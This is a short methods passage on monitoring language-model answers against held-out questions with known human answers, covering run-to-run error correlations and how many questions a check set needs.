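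To catch such changes, a user can exclude some questions with known human answers from any fitting, then rerun the whole procedure on them at regular intervals and whenever the model changes. Repeated runs of one version show how much variation to expect. In Bang and colleagues' tests of four strong models, the errors of two identical runs correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, so a much lower correlation with an earlier run suggests that the model has changed.

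The set also has to be large enough to include some of the worst tenth of questions, which account for much of a model's error. A random sample of ten questions would include none of that tenth 35% of the time, compared with about 0.5% of the time for a sample of fifty.
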